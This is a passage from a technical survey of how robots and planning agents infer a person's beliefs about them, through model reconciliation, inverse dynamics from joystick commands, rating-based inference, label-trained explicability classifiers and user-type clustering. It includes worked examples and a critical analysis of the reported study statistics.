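When nobody has a list of doubts and the person has no time for a long exchange, the robot can assume a standard user who knows less than it does. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati take M^R_h to be a simplified version of M^R in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018). They developed the idea further in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (2021). To simplify a model, they delete some facts wherever they occur in the preconditions, effects, starting state and goal. This only removes restrictions, so every plan that works in M^R also works in the simplified model. The user therefore has no reason to think the robot's plan will fail, but may think a simpler one would work.

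Their example is a rover that returns to its lander to recharge before collecting a rock sample. The user asks why it does not drive straight to the rock. Collecting a sample requires a battery level above 75%. The user may not know this, the rover's storage limits, or the state of its solar panels. The robot assumes the least informed user who could have asked this question and looks for a fact that would make the suggested plan fail. The battery requirement makes the plan fail whatever else the user knows, so the same explanation works for better-informed users. In the 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues prove that, for plans that fail outright, the shortest explanation for the least informed user is also the shortest for the actual user. Underestimating the user therefore does not make the explanation longer.

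The question also shows what the user knows. If an engineer asks why the rover does not charge from its solar cells on the way, the engineer evidently knows about the battery, so the robot only has to say that the panels are not active.

At the extreme, the robot can delete every fact and assume an empty model, in which any plan seems possible. The robot then needs no knowledge of the user, but it depends on the user to suggest an alternative, because it has no other clue to what needs explaining.

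The approach is less reliable when the user has false beliefs, not just gaps in knowledge. The robot can still show why the user's alternative fails by correcting the relevant facts. But the user may also think the robot's own plan cannot work, which a user with only gaps would never think. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting users ask separately about any step that looks impossible.

There is some evidence that people find simplified models easier to use. Sreedharan and colleagues had 28 students play a puzzle game in which they pushed a box to a target without knowing the rules. After each invalid move, half saw the full model of the game and half saw a simplified one. Those who saw the simplified model finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the others, and reported a lower workload, 8.4 against 10.1 on a 20-point scale. This supports leaving out detail, but the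 researchers did not check whether the simplified model resembled what any of the students believed.

In more recent work, simplification no longer depends on what the user knows. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) simplifies explanations because people cannot reason through a full planning problem as a computer can. Its robot chef explains that it cannot bake a cake because it has no whisk, and leaves out how its arm moves.

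### What the designer still has to list

An annotated model requires the designer to list everything the commander might believe, rather than decide what the commander does believe. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the robot has already learned the annotated model, and they built the ones in their tests so that the true model was always among the possibilities. Grover and colleagues make the same assumption. A robustness of 1 therefore means that an explanation works for every model on the list. If the commander thinks smoke will blind the robot's camera and the designer never considered smoke, the explanation still has a robustness of 1, and the commander may still object to the route.

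To be safe, the designer could mark every conceivable precondition and effect as possible. Sreedharan and colleagues note that an annotated model allows this if the robot knows the names of all the actions the person might expect. The two-model check would still work, but in the most permissive model almost any action could achieve almost anything. The robot would have to rule out many imaginary shortcuts, and Sreedharan and colleagues doubt that explanations from such a general model would be short.

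A designer who assumes a standard user still has to say which facts users may be missing, and can also rank those facts by difficulty. For a robot that puts away groceries, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest explaining with household rules first, such as keeping medicines in the medicine cabinet, and mentioning the limits of the robot's grip only if the rules do not answer the question.

The dialogue in *On Model Reconciliation* needs no such list and lets the commander object, but only in terms of facts that the robot's model already contains. If that model has no fact about smoke, the commander can reject the route but cannot explain why in a form the robot can use.

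## Inferring beliefs from how people steer and teach

A rescue commander may have to drive a robot without ever saying anything about it. Each push of the joystick depends on what the commander thinks the robot will do in response, so a record of those pushes contains information about M^R_h.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built an algorithm on this idea to interpret the actions of people who control a machine badly. Earlier methods mostly attributed bad control to random error or a known planning bias, such as impatience. Reddy and colleagues instead assume that the person is steering sensibly, but for a machine that behaves differently from the real one. Someone who ignores inertia will brake too late on every approach, and an observer can infer from the late braking how they expected the machine to behave.

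### Fitting the imagined machine

The method uses a Markov decision process, whose dynamics are the probabilities T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The program already has the real dynamics and estimates the ones the person imagines.

Write Q(s, a) for the total reward the person expects from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. The person picks action a with probability

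P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b),

where the sum runs over every available action b. If there are two commands with values of 2 and 0, the person picks the better one 88% of the time. Economists have long used the same formula to study sequences of choices, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, though they attribute the apparent randomness to circumstances that the researcher cannot see.

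The imagined dynamics enter through the values:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here the sum runs over the possible next states, R is the reward for the step, and γ makes later rewards count for less. V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′, b) is a smoothed version of the value of the best action in the next state. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual approach, takes T to be the real dynamics and searches for the R that makes the person's actions most probable. Reddy and colleagues instead give people tasks with a known reward and search for T.

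The program has to infer T from the person's recorded commands, because recorded outcomes show what the machine did, not what the person expected. It adjusts T and the Q-values together to make those commands as probable as possible, with a penalty wherever Q and T break the equation above. Each task has its own Q-values, but all tasks share one T.

Even when the goal is known, many different beliefs about the dynamics can fit the person's commands. If every recording has the same target, the program could infer that the person expects every command to lead straight there. Using several tasks rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person expects each command to do only what some real command could do in that state. This allows for someone who mixes up the buttons, but not for someone who expects to jump across the map.

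They first tested the method on simulated users. One had mixed up the four movement commands on a 7 × 7 grid. The program's estimate of this user's beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks, and was more accurate when the mix-up was the same everywhere than when it varied from cell to cell. Another user steered a dot with arrow keys as if each press moved it directly, when a press actually changed its speed and the dot kept drifting. The program correctly inferred that this user believed there was no inertia. All of these simulated users planned well given their mistaken beliefs, as the method assumes, so the results support the algorithm but don't show that people plan this way.

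### The lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. Each player made five unassisted attempts at each of nine landing sites, so the goal of every attempt was known. Their program compared 100 random settings of the game's seven physics parameters and computed which mix of them best explained the players' commands. Game speed mattered far more than the other six parameters. The best-fitting speed was slower than the real one, so people were playing as if the lander fell and responded more slowly than it did.

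The program then used this model to help players. When a player pressed a key, the program predicted where that would have taken the lander in the slower, imagined game, then chose the real command that came closest to the same result. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less (F(1,11) = 109.58 and 126.33, both p < 0.0001). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

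These results show that the fitted model was useful, but not that players held the belief it describes. Nobody asked them how fast they thought the lander fell. The help also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which would probably benefit most beginners whatever they believed, and Reddy and colleagues did not compare it with simply slowing the game down. They note that people may instead know the real dynamics but lack the mental capacity to plan with them, and so plan with a simpler version. This difference hardly matters for assistance, but it matters for explanation, because such a player would learn nothing from being told that the lander falls quickly.

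Some players played the assisted games first, so the model used to help each player came from earlier players' unassisted games. Reddy and colleagues later fitted a model to each player's own games and found that it matched the one used to help them. This suggests that beginners share a misconception or the same slow reactions.

### An odd goal or a false belief

The method depends on knowing what the person is trying to do. Suppose a nurse is steering a supply robot with a joystick. At a junction, pushing the stick left sends the robot to the storeroom and pushing it right sends the robot to the laundry. The nurse pushes right. The nurse may want the supplies in the laundry, which would be odd, or may want them in the storeroom and think the stick works the other way round because the robot is facing the nurse.

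Say the robot starts with a 5% probability that the nurse wants the laundry and, independently, a 20% probability that the nurse has the stick reversed. The room the nurse wants has a value of 2 and the other room 0, so the nurse makes the intended push 88% of the time.

| Goal | Belief about the stick | Probability before the push | Chance of pushing right | Probability after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
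| Storeroom | Correct | 76% | 12% | 31% |
| Storeroom | Reversed | 19% | 88% | 57% |
| Laundry | Correct | 4% | 88% | 12% |
| Laundry | Reversed | 1% | 12% | Under 1% |

Before the push, an ordinary goal with a false belief was 4.75 times as likely as an odd goal with a true belief. The push doesn't change that ratio, because both explanations predict the push equally well. If the nurse keeps pushing right at the same junction, the robot can rule out a slip of the hand, but the ratio will still come entirely from the starting probabilities.

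Reddy and colleagues also assume that the goal is known. If someone has asked the nurse to send the robot to the storeroom, both laundry rows disappear. One push to the right then raises the probability of a reversed belief from 20% to 65%, and a second raises it to 93%. The robot can then interpret commands with unknown goals, as long as the nurse's belief stays the same.

A different assumption would also work. If the robot comes to a bend where both rooms lie to the left, a nurse who understands the stick will push left whichever room they want, and a nurse who has it reversed will push right. The robot can then tell the two explanations apart without knowing the goal, but only if the nurse has the same belief about the stick everywhere and the two rooms are the only possible goals.

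Without some such assumption, no amount of watching is enough to identify a person's goal, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a goal plus a planner, the process that turns the goal into behaviour. If the planner can be anything, every goal fits every pattern of behaviour. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. For example, a nurse who wants to reach the storeroom and always chooses the best action behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid it and always chooses the worst, and the second description is hardly more complicated.

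*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) calls it pragmatic to collect behaviour on tasks with known rewards, as Reddy and colleagues did. One can also start with known beliefs and an unknown goal. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) works out when, in that case, a person's feedback determines how much they value each behaviour. The condition is that any two goals that would lead the person to give the same feedback must also assign every behaviour the same true value.

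### Estimating both from ratings

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, try to infer a person's goal and their beliefs about the robot together. They use people's ratings of the robot's behaviour, which people can give even if they can't drive it. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner skips the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know about this limit may give it a low rating, but would have rated it highly if they had known. A program that assumes the owner understands the robot will draw the wrong conclusion about what the owner wants.

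The method represents what the person wants as a set of weights on features of the situation, such as whether the robot is wet, and what the person believes as a set of transition probabilities for the robot. It uses both to compute how the person would expect the robot to act. It then predicts a rating by multiplying the highest possible rating by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the person would have given to the robot's actions. For example, if the person expected the robot's two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is √0.36 = 0.6, and the predicted rating on a scale up to 5 is 3.

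The program starts with a probability distribution over the weights and another over the believed dynamics. It then repeats three steps:

1. Draw sample weights and dynamics from the two distributions.
2. Compute the ratings that each sample predicts and compare them with the real ones.
3. Shift both distributions towards the samples that predict the ratings better, while taking the starting assumptions into account.

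In a simulation, Gong and Zhang gave the rater the false belief that the robot's up and down commands were swapped. When the program estimated both the rewards and the rater's belief about the robot, its error on the rewards was 12.17. When it assumed that the rater understood the robot, the error was 26.72, and the rewards it learned went in the opposite direction to the true ones.

Gong and Zhang then tested people, using a robot that fetches coffee. The robot can carry an umbrella to stay dry in the rain, but it may then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one. Gong and Zhang set the probabilities so that the humanoid was less likely to spill, but participants expected the opposite. On a five-point scale, they rated the risk of a spill with the umbrella at 3.58 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the wheeled robot. They also cared more about the humanoid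 getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

The joint method recovered both differences from the ratings alone. The version that ignored the false belief inferred that people cared *less* about the humanoid getting wet. A plausible reason is that someone who wants the robot to use an umbrella despite expecting a spill must strongly dislike it getting wet. A program that treats the umbrella as fairly safe can explain the same ratings with only a mild dislike of wet robots.

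The study had only 12 valid responses for each robot, and the participants' belief was false only because the experimenters had chosen the spill probabilities. The two survey questions also produced the same ordering as the algorithm, so asking the participants would have been enough in this case. The result is stronger evidence that ignoring false beliefs can reverse a conclusion than it is that the joint method can accurately measure one person's beliefs.

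Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's proof does not directly apply to their method, because they fix the planner in advance by assuming that the person works out the best behaviour under their own beliefs and rates the robot against it. They accept that several combinations of preferences and beliefs may still fit the ratings, and rely on their starting assumptions to choose among them. In simulations by Reddy and colleagues, however, a method that learned rewards and dynamics together did better than chance but much worse than one that first learned the dynamics from known tasks.

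### Newer evidence from feedback and teaching

A larger experiment has since tested the premise that people's beliefs about dynamics shape their feedback. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) had 211 people help plan routes for a cartoon elf who wanted a cookie and had to avoid holes in the ground. The goal was the same for everyone, but some participants read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. They then chose between routes, corrected routes, and placed obstacles to make the elf's planner try again. They never saw the elf move, so they could not learn by watching whether what they had read was true.

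In all three kinds of feedback, participants who read that the ground was stable gave feedback closer to the routes that are best on stable ground. On maps with pictures of grass, participants' ratings of the risk of slipping accounted for about 0.59 standard deviations of this shift, leaving another 0.48 unexplained. On icy maps, the figures were 0.33 and 0.66. The remainder may be due to beliefs that the single risk question didn't capture, or to people taking the text as a hint about what to choose. Either way, a robot that assumed everyone knew what the ground was really like would have mistaken a difference in beliefs for a difference in preferences.

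People's preferences about what a robot should do also depend on how well they think it will act. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly and worse if it doesn't, so a person's choice depends on how skilled they think the car is. In their model, people judge each action by what would happen if the car then drove as they expect it to.

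To test this, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing, with 46 people in each group. Those who saw the crash later preferred cautious driving more often. The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31, p = 0.015), and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. The researchers did not try to infer beliefs from these choices, and it would be hard to do so from the choices alone, because a person who prefers the cautious car may have a low opinion of its driving or may just dislike speed.

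A robot can avoid this ambiguity when it is being taught, because the teacher can state the aim of the lesson. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had 150 people teach a virtual robot a puzzle by showing it three tokens at a time. The teachers also wrote down what they meant to teach, in ten words or fewer. A language model matched this text to concepts from a list, and the program compared those concepts with what the robot had learned. If a teacher means to teach "large" and the robot learns "small", the teacher has probably misunderstood how the robot learns or picked the wrong tokens.

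The mismatch score is 1 minus the share of the concepts the robot learned that the teacher intended, so it does not count concepts that the teacher intended but the robot did not learn. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher means to show different shapes and colours, and the robot learns only about colours. Richter and colleagues give this a score of 0.5, but by their formula it should be 0, a perfect match.

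Teachers who received feedback based on this score taught the robot an average of 10.52 out of 13 concepts. The average was 9.54 for teachers who were told only whether the robot had learned something, and 8.88 for those with no such feedback. The difference between the first two groups was barely significant on a one-sided test. Teachers who received the mismatch feedback were no more likely to say they understood how the robot learns, so the feedback may have helped them avoid bad lessons without correcting the belief behind those lessons.

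Other recent work on household robots infers people's beliefs about the home, not about the robot. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) estimates what a teammate believes about a shared household environment. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) notices when someone is looking for an apple in the wrong place and fetches it from the refrigerator. Neither method would detect a person's belief that the robot can't open the refrigerator.

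### People who only watch

Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, raise three objections to using Reddy and colleagues' method to explain a robot's behaviour. One is that many observers cannot operate the robot. A new warehouse employee may be surprised by a robot's detour without knowing how to drive it, so there are no commands to learn from. The researchers therefore collect labels from observers instead of commands.

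They also object that the method requires the person and the robot to have the same reward function. This slightly overstates the requirement, since Reddy and colleagues only need to know the person's reward on the training tasks, whether or not the robot shares it. But that is much easier in a game, where an experimenter can assign a landing site, than when a robot has to find out what a passing employee wants. Gong and Zhang's method partly avoids both problems, because it uses ratings from people who only watch and estimates their preferences along with their beliefs.

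With both methods, the fitted model may not have the same form as the person's beliefs. In the lander study, the program could choose only among versions of the real game with different physics settings, such as game speed. A player might instead have thought that the engines were weak or that the lander was light. In the coffee study, the designers described the whole situation with six yes-or-no features. Such a model may predict a person's commands or ratings well but predict their reaction to an explanation poorly, because the robot would be correcting a belief in terms the person has never used.

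## Learning from labels: the warehouse study and user types

A warehouse employee who cannot drive a robot can still point out when one of its moves looks odd. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan and colleagues build a method on such judgements. Their robot carries packages from racks to a dispatch chute and recharges at a docking station, Station 1. It must also take boxes with the code #013 to Station 1, because they hold fragile goods that need inspection. A new part-time employee sees the robot occasionally drive to a distant spot and doesn't understand why.

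Describing the robot's entire model would overwhelm the employee. The employee could instead point to the odd step and have the robot give facts about it, but those may be the wrong facts. Suppose the robot is going to recharge and tells the employee that the station charges batteries. An employee who thinks the battery is already full will still be puzzled, because they need a fact about the battery. The robot therefore needs to know which facts would change the employee's mind. Sreedharan and colleagues learn which facts those are from people's answers, without writing down M^R_h.

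### Predicting whether a step makes sense

The data come from observers who receive some messages about the robot, watch what it does, and say whether each step makes sense. A step consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. For instance, the robot is in cell (1, 2), moves right and ends up in cell (2, 2). A message is an ordinary sentence about M^R, such as "the robot slips with probability 0.25 on grey cells". Each answer gives one training example, which contains the step, the messages the observer had received, and a label of 1 for "makes sense" or 0 for "inexplicable".

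If E is the set of messages, the labelling function that the robot would like to know is

L(⟨s, a, s′⟩, E) = 1 if the step can occur under an optimal policy for M^R_h + E, and 0 otherwise.

The robot can't compute L because it doesn't have M^R_h, so it trains a classifier, L̂, to predict the labels. The classifier doesn't depend on people working out optimal policies in their heads. If observers regard a slightly wasteful step as sensible, their labels will reflect that.

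To explain a sequence of steps, the program looks for the set of messages that minimises

cost(E) + α Σ [1 − L̂(step, E)].

The sum counts the steps the classifier predicts will be puzzling, and α weights each one against the cost of communicating. Suppose the robot has a full battery and takes a fragile box to the chute by way of Station 1. The classifier predicts that three steps of this detour will puzzle an employee who has been told nothing. Each message costs 1, and α is 2.

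| Messages | Cost of messages | Steps still puzzling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| "This box is fragile" | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| "Fragile boxes need to be inspected at Station 1" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The robot therefore gives only the message about inspection. If α were 0.2, silence would total 0.6 and the message 1, so the robot would say nothing and leave the employee puzzled. In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues rule this out by requiring that every step make sense, then choosing the messages that add least to the total. This approximates a minimally complete explanation without needing a model of the person.

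The method builds on *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015), which scored whole plans after people had labelled each step with the task it seemed to serve. That approach needs a balanced sample of sensible and odd plans, which is hard to draw from the enormous number of possible plans. The newer method needs only the steps the robot takes under its own optimal policy, paired with random sets of messages. This makes the data much easier to collect, but the classifier learns only about things the robot already does. It can help the robot explain a detour, but it is less useful for explicable planning because it predicts poorly which other route people would have expected.

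### Simulated observers

Sreedharan and colleagues first tested the method on simulated observers in three domains: a taxi that collects passengers on a 6 × 6 grid, a robot that crosses four connected rooms on a 9 × 9 grid, and a 9 × 9 warehouse. They ran 20 instances of each. In every instance, a program picked three parameters of the robot's model at random, such as the position of the station or the probability of slipping, and gave them random values. The altered model served as the observer's model, and each message reset one parameter to its true value. The program labelled a step inexplicable if the action was not optimal in the observer's model or if its result was impossible in that model.

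The classifier was a decision tree, which applies a series of simple tests to reach an answer, such as whether the robot has picked up the box. It trained on 900 labelled steps per instance for the rooms and the warehouse, and on about 220 for the taxi, where labels took longer to compute. The researchers report that even this simple classifier learned the effect of the messages easily.

However, these simulated observers suit the method because they follow the labelling function exactly, absorb every message, and are unaffected by the order of the messages. The simulations show that a small tree can learn the rule from a few hundred examples, but they can't show whether people's answers follow any rule that a tree could learn.

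### The warehouse study

Sreedharan and colleagues wanted to know whether people's reactions to the same messages would be too varied to learn from, even if everyone started with similar knowledge. They recruited 45 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They told all participants that the robot could not pass through racks, that it went to Station 1 when its battery was low, that a green sign meant a full battery, and that it had to take the shortest route to its goal. Participants also saw an example and took a short test on these facts.

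The robot then carried a fragile box to Station 1 with its green battery sign showing. Participants knew of only one reason for such a visit, and it did not apply, so the detour should have puzzled them. Each participant watched eight runs, the first with no message and the other seven each preceded by a different message, in random order. The researchers dropped seven people who found nothing odd in the first run and trained a decision tree on the answers of the remaining 38. Its inputs were the robot's position before and after the step, the action, whether the robot had slipped, and the messages.

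The tree predicted that the visit to Station 1 would puzzle someone who had received no message. It also predicted that one message, that fragile boxes need inspection at Station 1, would resolve the puzzle, because people could infer that this box was fragile. A minimally complete explanation would have been longer, because the search that finds it doesn't account for such inferences by the listener. In the rescue-map study, some participants left out facts that they expected a teammate to work out. Here the program learned from labels that it could do the same. A designer writing M^R_h by hand could easily have missed this.

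The prediction is based on fairly few people. If each participant received all seven messages, about half of them, or 19, would have heard the inspection rule before hearing that the box was fragile. The researchers did not test the single message on new participants.

The tree also predicted that people would accept every slip without explanation, but the study was a weak test of this. A slip tilted the picture of the robot but did not stop it from moving. Two of the seven messages were about slipping, so few participants saw a slip before learning that the robot could slip.

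### What the score of 0.935 means

The researchers measured the tree's performance with tenfold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, trained the tree on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The average score was 0.935. Whether this score is good depends on how many of the labels were "makes sense", because a program could score well by always giving the more common answer.

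In an earlier preprint, Sreedharan and colleagues reported the score but not the share of labels that were "inexplicable". The conference version gives that share for one random test split, where it was about 7%. On that split, a program that ignored the messages and always answered "makes sense" would score about 0.93. If the rest of the data was similar, the tree did only about half a percentage point better than that program would.

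For the same split, the researchers report a precision of 0.9637 and a recall of 0.9568. Precision is the share of the tree's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real positives that it finds. They don't state which label counts as positive, and it makes a large difference:

- If "makes sense" is positive, then out of 1,000 steps the tree correctly accepts about 890 of the 930 sensible ones but also accepts about 33 of the 70 puzzling ones. It catches only about half of the steps that need explaining, and its overall accuracy is 0.926, slightly below that of always answering "makes sense".
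- If "inexplicable" is positive, the tree catches 67 of the 70 puzzling steps and raises only two or three false alarms. Its accuracy is then above 0.99, which would be surprising when the cross-validation average was 0.935.

The figures could also be averages over both labels, which would put the tree somewhere between these extremes. A robot that missed half of the puzzling steps would stay silent about half the times it should explain itself. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to the tree's usefulness, which depends on how well it predicts people's answers on the few steps around Station 1, before and after each message. The prediction about fragile boxes suggests that the tree learned something there, but the researchers give no accuracy for those steps alone.

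The score also depends on whether the test data came from new people. Sreedharan and colleagues don't mention keeping each participant's answers together in either the training set or the test set. If they split the answers at random, the tree would have trained on some of a person's answers and been tested on others, whereas a robot in a warehouse would have to predict the reactions of an employee it had never met.

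*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the danger with a program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people always walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. If the program was trained on other records from all four, it can recognise each person by their speed and be right every time. For people it wasn't trained on, it is right about half the time. In real phone-sensor data from 30 people doing six everyday activities, the error rate was 2% when the training data included other records from the test people and 7 to 9% when it didn't.

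The gap was wider in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* (Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger, 2026), which predicted fear of reinjury from 623 hops by 72 people who had had knee ligament surgery. One classifier had an accuracy of 0.91 when hops by the same person could appear in both training and test data, and 0.66 when the researchers held out each person entirely.

The warehouse score is probably less inflated than that. The tree's inputs describe the robot and the messages, so they contain little that could identify a participant. They could still identify some people if they listed every message heard so far. There are 35 possible combinations of three messages from the seven and only 38 participants, so many combinations would belong to just one or two people. The score also can't be inflated by much, because 0.935 is so close to what a program would score by always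 answering "makes sense". But without a test on held-out participants, it is unknown how well the tree would do with a new employee.

The seven people whom the researchers dropped made up 16% of the sample. They may not have been paying attention, or they may have assumed that the robot had a good reason for its detour. Removing them made the remaining answers more alike, although the study was meant to find out how alike people's answers are.

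### Message order and memory

The method treats messages as a set, so hearing A then B counts the same as hearing B then A. This greatly reduces the data needed, because seven messages form 128 sets but 13,700 ordered sequences. Sreedharan and colleagues consider the assumption easy to meet, because the messages mostly state facts about a model.

Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020), in *Order Matters*, found signs that people do care about the order in which facts are given. In one experiment, participants told someone trapped in a damaged nuclear plant which passages were dangerous, one passage at a time. A program learned their preferred order from 21 usable responses. The researchers then gave new participants the same kind of facts in the learned order, in a random order, or in order of distance from the start, and asked them to plan the escape.

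| Order of messages | Correct plans | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 26 of 27 | 41.93 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52.47 |
| By distance | 8 of 12 | 58.35 |

The difference in correct plans between the learned and random orders could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used only 87 of 163 responses, leaving out people who failed a check question or took more than four minutes. If a confusing order pushed some people over the time limit, the remaining groups are not quite comparable. The learned order had a clearer, statistically significant advantage on workload. Zakershahrak and colleagues think that people revise their plan after every message, so an order that keeps reversing the plan takes more effort to follow. Order doesn't matter for a single message about fragile boxes, but in a longer explanation the robot might present the facts in an order that is hard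 to follow, even if the labelling model selects the right ones.

The method also assumes that people judge each step from the current state alone. Suppose an employee has confused the box codes and thinks that an ordinary box needs inspection. When the robot heads straight for the chute, the employee marks that step as inexplicable only because the robot has not been to Station 1 first. To make sense of the step, the employee needs a fact about the box codes. A classifier can learn this if its description of the state includes whether the robot has visited the station, but the designer has to think of including it.

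Sreedharan and colleagues also tried a version of the warehouse in which the person expects the robot to visit two places and keeps track of which it has visited. A sequence model, which takes earlier steps into account, predicted the labels with 80% accuracy. They see this as a sign that the method can be extended, but the figure is as hard to judge as the 0.935 without knowing how common each label was. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* instead considers pairs of consecutive actions, which can capture a sudden change of direction but not the effect of anything the robot did earlier.

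### Users with different false beliefs

The warehouse participants had similar beliefs because the experimenters had given them the same facts and tested them on those facts. The textbook by Sreedharan and colleagues recommends the method when the eventual user will resemble the people who supplied the labels. Where users differ, the 2019 paper suggests sorting them into groups and learning a separate labelling model for each group. *Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) develops this approach in full.

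In their example, a robot has to bring a disaster victim to a shelter. It earns extra reward for useful actions on the way, such as picking up a first-aid kit, and it can cross rubble and puddles without harm. A human supervisor judges its behaviour. Each of the five types of supervisor wrongly thinks that two things count against the robot.

| Type | What they wrongly count against the robot |
|---|---|
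| A | Picking up a meal can; extinguishing a fire |
| B | Picking up the first-aid kit; entering a cell with a fence |
| C | Checking the forest for fire; entering a cell with rubble |
| D | Checking the victim's health; entering a cell with smoke |
| E | Refuelling; entering a cell with a puddle |

The robot doesn't know these types in advance. It finds them from the labels of a group of observers:

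1. It trains a separate labelling model for each observer.
2. It uses that model to find the smallest set of messages that would make every step the observer labelled make sense. It records the set as a row of ones and zeros, with one digit for each possible message.
3. It groups observers with similar rows, trying every number of groups from one up to the number of observers.
4. It picks the number beyond which further splitting brings little improvement, and trains one labelling model on the pooled answers of each group.

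When there is one message for each of the ten false beliefs, a type B supervisor's row has ones for the first-aid kit and the fence. All type B supervisors have the same row, which differs from a type E supervisor's row in four places.

The robot measures improvement by counting disagreements, which are pairs of answers within a group that give different labels to the same step after the same messages. Suppose there are three observers of each of five types, and all fifteen label the first-aid step without having received any message. If they are all in one group, the three Bs disagree with the twelve others, which makes 36 disagreements on that step alone. With five groups, one for each type, there are no disagreements. A sixth group can't reduce the count further, so the robot uses five.

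Soni and colleagues tested this on simulated observers, three of each type. The program found the five types in the disaster domain and sorted the observers correctly in versions of the four-rooms domain with two and three types. With four types, it merged two of them because their false beliefs made no difference to any of the steps they had labelled. This merger does no harm until the robot does something that puzzles only one of the two types.

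Collecting the same data from people would be harder. Each simulated observer in the disaster domain supplied 300 labels, and each label answered a hypothetical question about whether a step would make sense to the observer after a given set of messages. A simulated observer can be reset between questions, but a person who has read that the robot can cross puddles safely can't unlearn it. Soni and colleagues warn that the interaction needed to learn a new user's model could change that model, and the same is true for the observers who supply the labels.

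### Working out a new user's type

When the robot meets a new supervisor, it has a labelling model for each type but doesn't know which one applies. Soni and colleagues treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that the robot can't see part of the state, in this case the supervisor's type. The robot reveals its plan one step at a time, and after each one the supervisor labels all the steps so far. Before the next step, the robot can add messages or carry on.

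Every label is evidence about the type. Suppose the robot starts by giving each of the five types a probability of 20%. It picks up the first-aid kit without comment, and the supervisor marks this as unexpected. If the labelling models are right 98% of the time, a type B would give this label with probability 0.98 and any other type with probability 0.02. The probability of type B becomes

0.98 / (0.98 + 4 × 0.02) = 0.92.

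The robot can now explain the first-aid kit and, before it reaches the fence, mention that it can cross fences safely. It inferred the supervisor's belief about fences without asking, because observers who were wrong about first-aid kits had also been wrong about fences. If a supervisor accepts the first-aid step, they are almost certainly not type B, and the probability of each other type rises to about 25%.

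The robot can therefore learn about the supervisor's type by staying silent. If a step would puzzle one type and not another, the robot can leave it unexplained and see what the supervisor does. To decide whether this is worthwhile, the planner weighs the penalty for sending messages against the penalty for puzzling steps. A step that remains puzzling adds to the penalty again at every later stage, so an early message usually lowers the total. If the first of ten steps puzzles the supervisor throughout, it adds 10 to the total, whereas a message that clears it up might add only 1.

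At every stage, the formula for updating the probabilities multiplies in the labels for all the steps so far, including those it has already used, so a mistaken label can be counted repeatedly. If a type B supervisor accepts the first-aid step by mistake and leaves that label unchanged, the odds of B against each other type fall by a factor of 49 at every stage, which comes to a factor of more than 100,000 after three stages. Even if the supervisor is then puzzled by the fence, it will be hard for the robot to recover. Using only new or changed labels would reduce the problem.

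In the simulations, Soni and colleagues compared their method with an ideal robot that knew each user's type from the start. With a penalty of 1 for each message and each puzzling step, the ideal robot's total penalty averaged 1.73 in the disaster domain. Their two best planners added 0.93 to this, while a robot with one labelling model for everybody added 12.06. That last figure may reflect only a few unexplained steps, since each counts many times. One of the two best planners looked two steps ahead and could choose messages to find out the user's type. The other ignored the value of such information and did just as well, because the labels usually revealed the type anyway.

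### A study with assigned types

Soni and colleagues also tested personalised explanations on 40 people. They assigned each participant one of the five types and taught them that type's view of the disaster domain, including its two mistakes. Participants then watched the robot and labelled its steps. For half of the participants, the robot inferred their type from their labels and chose messages to match. For the other half, it gave conformant explanations, meant to work for all five types.

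| Average per participant | Conformant | Personalised | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 120.48 seconds | 100.85 seconds | 0.04 |
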